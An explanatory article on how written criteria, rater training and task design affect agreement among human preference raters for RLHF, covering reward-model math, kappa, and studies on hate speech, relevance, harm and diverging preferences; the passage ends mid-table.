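# How written criteria, selection and training affect the consistency of human preference raters

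## How human ratings train AI models and how consistency is measured

A preference rating is a person's judgement that one answer from an AI model is better than another, or a score that implies such a judgement. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect tens of thousands of these ratings and train their models on them. The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, include contractors, volunteers, and doctors or lawyers who rate answers in their own field.

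Developers cannot review every rating, so they write down what counts as a better answer, choose people who seem likely to apply those criteria well, train them, bind them by contract, and check samples of their work. Whether this is enough depends partly on whether the ratings need only be consistent or also correct, since raters can agree with one another and still be wrong.

### From one rating to a trained model

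Suppose a user asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model produces two answers, A and B. A rater reads the question (the prompt) and both answers, and marks which is better. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common formats: a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale with no tie option. HelpSteer3, a public set of 40,000 rated pairs, uses a scale from –3 to 3, according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). Developers often discard the finer grades before training and keep only which answer won. They ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

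The ratings then go into a reward model, a model that learns to predict which answer raters would prefer. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that produces a single number, the score, for each answer. The standard way to connect scores with ratings is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Lambert derives in the same textbook:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

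P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The symbol σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where exp is the exponential function. It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the probability is 0.73, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 0.88.

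Fitting the model means finding scores that make the actual ratings as probable as possible. For each rated pair, the training program computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and it adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If A scores one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. In the second case, the adjustment moves the two scores closer together.

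The formula allows for some disagreement because it treats each rating as a noisy sign of an underlying strength, but inconsistency still weakens the training signal. If careful raters would prefer A to B nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If half of the ratings are really coin flips, A wins only 70% of the time and the gap shrinks to about 0.85, though the reward model still puts A above B. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they all point the same way. If enough raters favour the longer answer regardless of its content, the order can reverse, and collecting more ratings of the same kind only reinforces the wrong order.

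The last step is to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential version of the whole process at OpenAI. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune the language model GPT-3. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so one careless ranking can add dozens of bad comparisons to the data. Next, the language model answered prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limited how much training could exploit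 the reward model's mistakes. Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In that last stage, the reward model replaces the raters and applies their habits, good and bad, to answers none of them has read. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the ratings.

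### What human ratings still do in 2026

Human ratings are no longer the only feedback used to train models. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers reward the model for passing the check. For other tasks, they supplement human ratings with feedback from other AI models and with rubrics, which are scoring checklists. Rubrics and preference ratings are the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks without an automatic check, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026).

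*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model whose training combines most of these. The main stage of reinforcement learning covers 21 training environments, including mathematics, code and safety, and uses a fixed rubric to supply the reward for some instruction-following tasks. A final, separate RLHF stage aims to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. NVIDIA trained the reward model for this stage on HelpSteer3, votes by users of the public comparison site Arena, and some newer human preference data.

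This reward model is a newer, generative type that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring and ranking them, as *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes. Several studies cited in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) report that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. They still depend on human raters, because their training rewards them for matching reference rankings and scores, many of which come from people.

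The largest American developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that crowd workers select preferred answers, evaluate safety, and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning but does not state whether people or models supplied the preferences. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) confirms that Google used human-preference data in the later training of its Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI and its vendors create training data, some of it with experienced professionals, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not mention preference ratings. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses human "AI trainers" much as Google uses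 its thousands of quality raters.

Rubrics depend on human judgement. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, described the work of Mercor, a company with tens of thousands of experts under contract. The experts write rubrics after consulting others in their field, then use them to grade answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used preference ratings to train a model to write rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) tested machine-written rubrics against 1,147 pairs with human preference labels.

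Some teams collect no new ratings. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, uses an existing open reward model. Lambert points out that the split between human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. It seems safe to say that several leading developers still use human ratings, but any estimate of the human share would be much less certain.

### Three kinds of consistency, and correctness

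Ratings can be consistent in several ways. Agreement between raters means that two people give the same judgement on the same item. Self-consistency means that one rater gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. Ratings can also match the judgements of the people who wrote the criteria, which a developer can measure by having those people label a sample of the items.

Raters can easily be consistent in one of these senses but not in others. A rater with a strong taste for bullet points may be self-consistent but agree with no one else. Two raters who misread an instruction in the same way will agree with each other but not with its author. A rater who understands the criteria exactly as the author does may still judge the same close call differently on different days.

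Correctness is separate from all of them. A rating is correct if the answer it favours really is better by the criterion in question. In the example of the two medicines, answer A might be fluent but wrongly reassuring, while answer B is clumsy but rightly warns of a dangerous interaction. Two raters with no medical training may both choose A for accuracy, and choose it again a month later. The person who wrote the criteria, who also has no medical training, may choose it too. The ratings would then be perfectly consistent by every measure, but wrong. A correct rating does not mean the chosen answer is free of errors. As Lambert stresses, it is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer shown may contain some.

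Which ratings count as correct also depends on why a developer uses human raters, and Coyne distinguishes three reasons. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Their aim is then to match the designers, who can overrule any rating they disagree with. Raters may instead provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find something offensive. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a model should behave. High agreement is a good sign when there is a single standard for raters to meet. But Coyne argues that designers should not expect much agreement when they want to capture the range of views in a population, and that treating the disagreement as noise discards the information they wanted to collect.

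### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and a researcher, give the same judgement. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (give or take 1.5 points). A separate group, whose ratings were not used for training, reached 77.3%. They compare these rates with an earlier project on summaries, in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training set with 72.4% accuracy, about the rate at which those raters agreed with each other, and the choices of raters outside it with 69.6% accuracy.

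The agreement rate between two raters limits how accurate they can be on average. When they choose different answers and one answer is better, exactly one rater is right, so with 27.4% disagreement their average accuracy cannot exceed 86.3%. The agreement rate alone does not show that the raters are accurate, however. If both were right equally often and their errors were independent, 72.6% agreement would be consistent with an accuracy of either about 84% or about 16%. Errors are often not independent, because raters share misconceptions, and in that case even raters who agree very often can have poor accuracy.

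The agreement rate is also misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check 100 answers for unfairness to groups of people. Each rater labels 10 answers unfair, and their labels match on 88 of the 100.

| | Rater 2: unfair | Rater 2: fair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unfair | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Rater 1: fair | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

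The two raters agree on 88% of the answers, but of the 10 that Rater 1 calls unfair, Rater 2 calls only 4 unfair. Most of the agreement comes from answers that nearly anyone would call fair.

Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with what the two raters would reach if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

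By chance, both raters would call an answer unfair 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, and both would call it fair 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.33, a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

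When raters choose between two answers and each position, left or right, wins about half the time, chance agreement is only 50%, so an agreement rate of 72.6% gives a kappa of 0.45. The agreement rate is lower than in the previous example, but kappa is higher. Neither figure therefore means much without the base rates, and written criteria that change how often raters use a label can move kappa and the agreement rate by different amounts.

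This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two sets of labels. They can come from two raters, from one rater's first and second pass over the same items, or from a rater and the author of the criteria. In every case it measures agreement, so the medicine example would get a perfect score. Coyne also names Fleiss' kappa, which handles larger groups of raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for missing ratings and graded scales.

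### Individual checks and indirect supervision

The most direct way to check the quality of ratings is to have a second person review each one before anyone uses it. This is labour-intensive because raters spend most of their time reading the prompt and both answers, and a reviewer has to read them too to form an independent view.

At five minutes per rating, rating a set the size of HelpSteer3, with 40,000 pairs, takes about 3,330 hours. Having a second person fully review every rating at the same pace doubles that. If the two people disagree as often as OpenAI's raters did in 2022, about 11,000 pairs need a third opinion, which adds some 910 hours. A reviewer could save time by glancing at each verdict and approving whatever looks plausible, but would then catch only obvious errors. Even a thorough review adds little correctness if the reviewer and the rater tend to miss the same things.

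The alternative is indirect supervision, which relies on criteria, selection, training, incentives and sample checks instead of a check of every rating. In the example above, rechecking a random 5% of the pairs takes about 170 hours instead of 3,330. A sample of that size can show that a rater is careless or that a criterion confuses people, but the other 38,000 ratings go into the reward model unchecked.

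## What written criteria do to agreement between raters

Written criteria probably take the least work of any part of indirect supervision, because a developer writes them once and every rater can use them. They can greatly increase agreement between raters, though a short definition may have no effect. Some projects shouldn't aim for high agreement.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

A developer can ask raters to apply a rule or to give their own opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. In prescriptive rating, the developer chooses one view of what counts as better, writes it down, and expects every rater to apply it, including those who disagree. A social media company needs such labels to train a model that enforces its content policy.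 In descriptive rating, raters report their own views, and the developer learns how those views differ.

If all raters are supposed to apply the same rule, a disagreement shows that somebody misapplied it or that the rule has a gap, and the developer can fix either problem. If raters are giving their own opinions, known as descriptive rating, an unusual answer may be a sincere minority view or a slip, and the developer can't tell which from the label alone. Descriptive rating also takes many more people. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of a population's views needs dozens or even hundreds of raters for each item. They cite a project that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

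Prescriptive rating requires someone to decide whose view becomes the rule, and that person may disregard minorities when choosing. Writing the rule down at least lets outsiders see that view and object to it.

Röttger and colleagues are most critical of projects that never choose between holding raters to one standard and surveying their opinions. Raters who get brief, vague instructions fill the gaps with their own views, so the developer gets neither a consistent standard nor a proper survey.

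### An experiment with 60 raters

To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful, and only the instructions differed between groups.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
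|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The opinion group's agreement rate and kappa imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so the group's 73.9% is only slightly better than chance.

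Raters given the definition agreed no more than raters asked for their personal opinion. The definition classed a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, which left each rater to decide what was abusive. The opinion and definition groups also showed no systematic difference in which posts their raters disagreed on, which suggests that raters with only a definition fell back on their own views. The detail in the full guidelines most likely explains the jump to 0.78, although that group's prompt also asked raters to set their feelings aside.

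The jump is probably so large partly because Röttger and colleagues picked only posts that had split three earlier raters two to one, which left plenty of disagreement to remove. They note that on clear-cut posts, raters can agree very well even with minimal guidelines.

A hate speech label is also simpler than a preference rating. It is a yes-or-no answer about one short text, while a preference rating may require weighing accuracy, tone and completeness across two long ones. The high kappa does not show that the labels were correct. Raters following a guideline to mark every post with a swear word as hateful would probably have a high kappa too.

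### Criteria for choosing between two answers

Kappas for preference ratings tend to be lower than 0.78. The experts who compared research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, for example, reached 0.43. There is less evidence on how much criteria help with preference ratings, but Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LMUnit* in a small experiment with 15 experienced raters and 20 queries.

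One group of raters simply chose the answer they preferred, and their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.04. A second group, which first assessed each answer against a five-point quality specification, had a kappa of 0.32. A third group had a kappa of 0.52 after first answering yes-or-no questions written for the particular query, such as whether the answer mentions a specific regulation.

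The paper's agreement percentages (71%, 80% and 86%) look too high for these kappas. If each group had five raters, the percentages match the average share of raters who sided with the majority. The paper's counts of unanimous and divided queries then imply that any two raters in a group agreed about 54%, 67% and 77% of the time.

With so few raters and queries, a handful of different choices would change these figures noticeably, but the direction is consistent with the hate speech experiment. Writing the questions takes considerable work. Four experienced raters wrote four to eight for each query, so 40,000 different queries would need 160,000 to 320,000 questions. The people who write the questions also take over part of the judgement from the raters. If they leave out something important, the raters may agree because they all overlook it.

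A high agreement rate also doesn't prove that raters used the criteria. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) gave two pairs of people 12 guidelines for judging whether 200 sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. The pair who labeled the sentences in the usual way said they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and relied more on their own criteria as the work went on.

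The other pair never saw the labels. They only named the guidelines that applied to each sentence, and the researchers later converted these into labels. The two people named different guidelines in 115 cases, but in 66 of those their choices still led to the same label, which an ordinary agreement rate would count as agreement. Naming guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labelling, so it seems better suited to a sample than to a whole dataset. With only two people per pair, the exact proportions mean little.

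### When high agreement is the wrong goal

A developer should decide what the raters are for before trying to make them agree. Coyne describes three roles, in which raters extend the designers' judgement, give evidence, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Each role leads to different advice about agreement. The table lists evidence about facts separately from evidence about public opinion, with Coyne's examples slightly shortened.

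| Role | Example | Question that suits the role | Aim for high agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes |
| Give evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Yes |
| Give evidence about public opinion | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Would most people find this offensive? | No |
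| Decide as representatives | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Should the system be able to produce this answer? | No |

When raters extend the designers' judgement, high agreement is a sensible goal, but agreement with the designers' own labels is the better test.

Agreement about facts is useful because raters who know the subject and judge independently are more likely to converge on the truth than on the same mistake. Written criteria can make that agreement weaker evidence of the truth. If raters must treat any answer that recommends seeing a doctor as more accurate, they will agree more about accuracy, but because of the rule and not because of what they know about medicine. A guideline to penalise wrong doses also won't help a rater who doesn't know the right dose.

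Public opinion is different, because low agreement between raters can be accurate. Suppose 60% of people find a certain kind of lyric offensive and 40% don't. In a perfect survey, two randomly chosen raters would agree on such a lyric 52% of the time, and if every item were split this way, kappa would be 0. Guidelines that raised agreement to 94% would hide how divided people are.

Coyne's advice against measuring agreement for any question about public opinion seems slightly too strict. Raters should disagree on "Do you find this offensive?" when the public is divided. But "Would most people find this offensive?" has one right answer, so disagreement on it shows that some raters have misjudged the public.

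Raters with authority settle questions that have no agreed answer, as a legislature does, and can do so by majority vote. A developer who removes dissenters, or trains them to agree with the company, makes the group less representative, which removes the reason for accepting the result. Coyne therefore considers it incoherent to treat the same raters as both representatives of the public and extensions of the designers.

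Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, asked raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take this as a request to follow company policy, personal judgement or community standards. Coyne suspects that this ambiguity partly explains the low agreement in many RLHF projects, which is plausible but untested. Coyne proposes rating different qualities separately. For instance, people with medical knowledge would judge doses, while company policy would determine the tone. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how to weigh the separate ratings against each other.

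### What usable criteria contain

If a developer wants one standard, the criteria should start by defining it. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* define accuracy as containing accurate information, not misleading the user, and including everything relevant. The definition group's results in Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggest that definitions this short do little on their own. A definition is more useful if it describes something a rater can find in the answer. For the question about two medicines, "unsafe" could mean that the answer calls the combination safe without mentioning a known serious interaction.

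Röttger and colleagues also recommend explanations and illustrative examples. The examples should include positive and negative cases, preferably close to the boundary, because raters need little help with obvious ones. Stating exceptions can serve some of the same purpose. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) includes exceptions in some of its rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. For example, Sparrow should not offer financial advice but may answer general questions about investment.

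Most answers involve several criteria, so raters also need an order of priority. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three situations:

- **Consensus:** every principle favours the same answer, so the principles settle the choice.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers, so the rater has to decide which matters more.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer, so the rater chooses for some reason outside the criteria.

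If written criteria don't rank their principles, raters decide the order themselves. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) cites an analysis showing that the priority given to each principle in practice can vary between datasets and between raters.

Mercor asks raters to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and to explain any trade-offs they make. Raters can still interpret this order differently. One may use accuracy only to break ties in helpfulness, so that a slightly more helpful answer beats a much more accurate one, while another may give helpfulness somewhat more weight. A threshold would be clearer, such as a rule that an answer with a dangerous error always loses to one without, however well written it is. When a rater has no preference, the developer can let them record a tie or skip the item.

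No set of criteria covers everything, so raters need a way to ask about hard cases. Ouyang and colleagues answered such questions in a shared chat room, and Anthropic's researchers used a Slack channel in a 2022 project. The answers should go into the written criteria, or only the people who saw the conversation will benefit. Coyne points out that a shared channel suits raters who are meant to apply the designers' judgement to new cases. In the Anthropic project, raters were mostly free to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so the channel made their judgements less independent than the researchers wanted, though Coyne accepts that it may have been necessary in practice.

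All of this makes guidelines longer. Röttger and colleagues mention a 300-page set of content guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower leaked in 2021. Long guidelines require more training and more time per item, and Ruggeri and colleagues' raters didn't always look at even a list of 12. It is also hard to tell which parts are worth including. Röttger and colleagues gave their raters the full guidelines at once, so their result doesn't show how much the definitions or the examples each contributed.

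### Judging one rule at a time

Glaese and colleagues made the task easier for raters by showing them one rule at a time. Sparrow had 23 short rules, each understandable without the others. Some prohibited harm, such as threats or stereotypes. Others prohibited false claims, such as pretending to have a body, or required helpful behaviour, such as staying on topic. The rater tried to get Sparrow to break the rule in conversation, then marked on a five-point scale whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several answers.

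To test whether specific rules improve agreement, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with an early version of the model. Two raters independently judged each conversation on each specific rule and on one general rule against harmful statements. The researchers then combined the specific judgements into a single judgement of whether the conversation broke any specific harm rule, so that both approaches produced one yes-or-no answer.

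Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa, was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one. The 95% confidence intervals (0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46) don't overlap. Agreement was still low on some of the subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

Listing the rules in the instructions was less effective than asking about them one by one. Raters who tried to provoke harm of any kind, with all the specific harm rules listed as examples, were less likely to elicit financial advice than raters who worked on the rule against financial advice alone. But at least 19 of 566 conversations that targeted the general rule against harm revealed harms that no specific rule covered, so it makes sense to keep one general rule alongside the specific ones.

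Judging each rule separately also helped the reward model. Glaese and colleagues trained one model to predict violations of a given rule and another to predict whether a conversation was unsafe overall, using the same ratings. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen violation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen conversation without one. The rule-by-rule model scored 0.85 and the general one 0.77, or 0.81 and 0.69 with half the training data. The two models also differed in design, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

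When raters judge each rule separately, the developer has to set the priorities instead of the raters. A rater only has to say whether Sparrow made a threat, not whether the threat outweighs a useful answer. In training, a formula added the preference scores to the average of the rule scores, so the researchers decided how much each counted. The preference scores still came from overall judgements, which remained inconsistent. When raters chose the best of three answers, they agreed 67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.44.

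### Asking about a feature or about a rule

Splitting a criterion into parts can change the verdicts as well as their consistency. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this with invented rules for four settings: clothing at an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They used 2,000 images or short texts per setting and collected 20 judgements of each item under each of two conditions.

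In one condition, participants marked which of the three features were present, without knowing about any rule. If they marked at least one, the researchers counted a violation. In the other condition, participants read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their verdict. Logically, both methods should give the same result.

The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Verdicts differed significantly between the two conditions for 38% of the meals, and for 63% of the more contentious ones, where at least 20% of the feature-based judgements went against the rest. Participants who judged whether the rule was broken also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, so the prospect of a verdict seems to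 have affected what they counted as high sugar or a large dog.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap. Giving context to the people who judged features, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove it. Changing the order of verdict and reasons, or asking about compliance instead of violation, made no significant difference. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could hurt someone, while a wrong description seems harmless, but they did not test this directly.

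The difference carried over into models trained on the feature answers, which reported too many violations when tested against people's direct verdicts. Training on the feature answers reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the training data.

These were simple rules about pictures and comments, so the gap could differ in size, and perhaps in direction, for preference ratings. But developers face the same choice whenever they replace an overall judgement with a checklist. Glaese and colleagues asked raters directly whether Sparrow had broken the rule. Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked about features first but left the final choice to the rater, who picked the answer that passed the most tests 89% of the time. A developer who computed the preference from the checklist alone would have overruled the raters in the other 11% of cases.

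That may be the right decision if the checklist captures exactly what the developer wants. But if the aim is to reproduce the verdict people would reach, the developer has to ask raters for that verdict, at least on a sample, because high agreement on the features wouldn't show whether the checklist leads to the same verdict.

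## Disagreement that written criteria do not remove

Raters who follow detailed criteria still disagree. A clearer rule or a closer look can settle some of these disagreements, because the raters can find out the answer. Others reflect differences in taste, values or guesses about what the user wanted, and a developer can end them only by choosing one view. Raters can disagree in this way about relevance to the question and fairness to groups of people, two of the most common criteria.

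### Relevance to the question

Relevance may seem the easier criterion because it requires no moral judgement. Much of the evidence on how well people agree about relevance comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search engine evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TREC's assessors judge whether documents are relevant to a topic. In the older collections, each topic comes with a narrative, a short paragraph describing what a relevant document must contain.

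Ellen Voorhees had three assessors judge documents for each of 50 such topics. She measured overlap, the number of documents that all the assessors being compared called relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. Overlap ranged from 0.42 to 0.49 for two assessors and fell to 0.30 for all three, according to *Implications of Inter-Rater Agreement on a Student Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2010). With an overlap of 0.45, two assessors who each call 100 documents relevant have about 62 of them in common. Students agreed with each other about as much as TREC's assessors did, with an average overlap of 0.42 in *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012).

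Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's study with 43 newer topics, which are short search queries without narratives. The graders were eight academics who study search. Two of them graded the passages for each query on a four-point scale. Agreement between these two and the official assessor, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.17 to 0.28, depending on the group of queries. Merging the grades into relevant and not relevant raised it to between 0.31 and 0.44.

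One query was about types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, caused by cerebral palsy. One academic imagined someone who had a sibling with cerebral palsy and wanted to know what to expect. The other rejected nearly every passage because they imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between the two conditions. Kappa for this query was 0.06.

A narrative would rule out one of these readings, but Voorhees's assessors had narratives and still disagreed. Parry and colleagues tried fixed narratives on three queries and concluded that the ambiguity of the query mattered more than the narrative. But their figures compare hard queries with easier ones, not the same query with and without a narrative, so they don't show how much a narrative helps.

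*Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports that a second NIST assessor applied the same criteria to 28 combinations of topic and language. Even when the organisers counted adjacent grades as a match, agreement was substantial only for Chinese documents, and was moderate for Russian and fair for Persian.

*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) suggests that assessors can disagree because the one who develops a topic knows what they were looking for, while a second assessor has only the written version and must interpret it. Most people who rate chatbot answers are in the second assessor's position, because a stranger wrote the prompt.

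Parry and colleagues found that even when assessors disagreed about individual documents, their judgements ranked search systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, although some newer systems moved up or down. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to know which of two models is better overall, but it helps less with a reward model, which has to score answers one at a time.

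### Fairness and harm

Recent studies of how judgements vary with the rater's background mostly cover harm or offence, so they are only indirect evidence about fairness. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful 150 requests to an AI model were according to their own values. Most of the requests were borderline by design.

Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Race, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own.

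These figures suggest that a rater's background is a poor guide to how that person will rate a particular request. They do not mean that people agreed, because traits and request features together account for only about a third of the variation, and two people with the same background can also disagree.

Country and language may matter more. For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had local raters in six Asian countries and territories judge whether model responses were safe and culturally appropriate. For example, a response that recommends a clock as a gift is safe but offensive in Chinese-speaking cultures, where the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Three people rated each response and consulted written standards in borderline cases.

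Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.91 and 1.00 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India. Values close to 1 are unusual for judgements of this kind. They could mean that the standards were clear, that the cases were easy, or that the raters had discussed their answers. In South Korea, alpha was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Contractors rated the English prompts and nine of the paper's co-authors rated the Korean ones, so language may not be the reason for the difference.

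The wording of the question also affects raters' answers. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters judged whether AI-generated images were harmful to themselves and whether they were harmful to others. The average gap between the two answers was smaller among women than among men. A criterion that mentions only "harm" leaves each rater to decide whose harm counts, but a better rule could easily fix this.

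The table compares these results with two from earlier studies of harm. All the figures are Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judgement | Guidance | Source | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, four grades | Definitions of the grades | Parry and colleagues | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Relevance, two categories | Definitions of the grades | Parry and colleagues | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Safety and cultural appropriateness | Written standards | Parrish and colleagues | 0.35 to 1.00 |
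| Breach of any harm rule | Specific rules, one at a time | Glaese and colleagues | 0.53 |
| Hate speech | Detailed guidelines | Röttger and colleagues | 0.78 |

On these figures, raters agree no better on relevance than on fairness. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different material and kappa depends on how many items are borderline. A plausible reason for the result is that relevance depends on what a stranger meant by a query, which a developer cannot decide. For fairness, the developer can decide which groups the rule protects and which remarks break it, and raters can then apply that decision.

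### Ten reasons for preferring different answers

A preference rating combines relevance with everything else a person may like or dislike about an answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people rated each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

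By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging, or about 31% of the two datasets combined. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements, such as strong preferences for opposite answers, much more than small ones, such as when one rater has a slight preference and another calls a tie.

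Errors alone can produce a high share of diverging pairs, even when raters have the same tastes. If four raters each chose the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of one another, they would split on 34% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the diverging pairs and identified ten causes, often more than one for the same pair. They concluded that personal preferences explain most of the disagreement, with factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts contributing to over 75% of cases.

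Their list of ten causes does not separate disagreements that a better rule could resolve from those in which the developer has to choose an answer for the raters. A better rule can help if careful raters could find the answer in the prompt, the response or a reference work. The developer has to choose if well-informed, careful raters would still disagree. Three of the ten causes are of the first kind.

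| Cause | Typical disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Some raters miss a mistake or think it minor | 14% | 24% | Better rule: check the claims and treat serious errors as decisive |
| Capabilities | Should the model attempt a garbled sum or say it can't? | 4% | 4% | Better rule: prefer a correct attempt if the task is possible |
| Complexity | How technical should an explanation of Schrödinger's cat be? | 10% | 10% | Better rule: match the knowledge the user shows |
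| Unclear prompt | Does pretending to be a database mean describing one or acting like one? | 20% | 22% | Decree |
| Length | 53 words or 356 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace? | 38% | 44% | Decree |
| Format | Lists or headings? | 20% | 32% | Decree |
| Aesthetic taste | Which recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" is better? | 14% | 22% | Decree |
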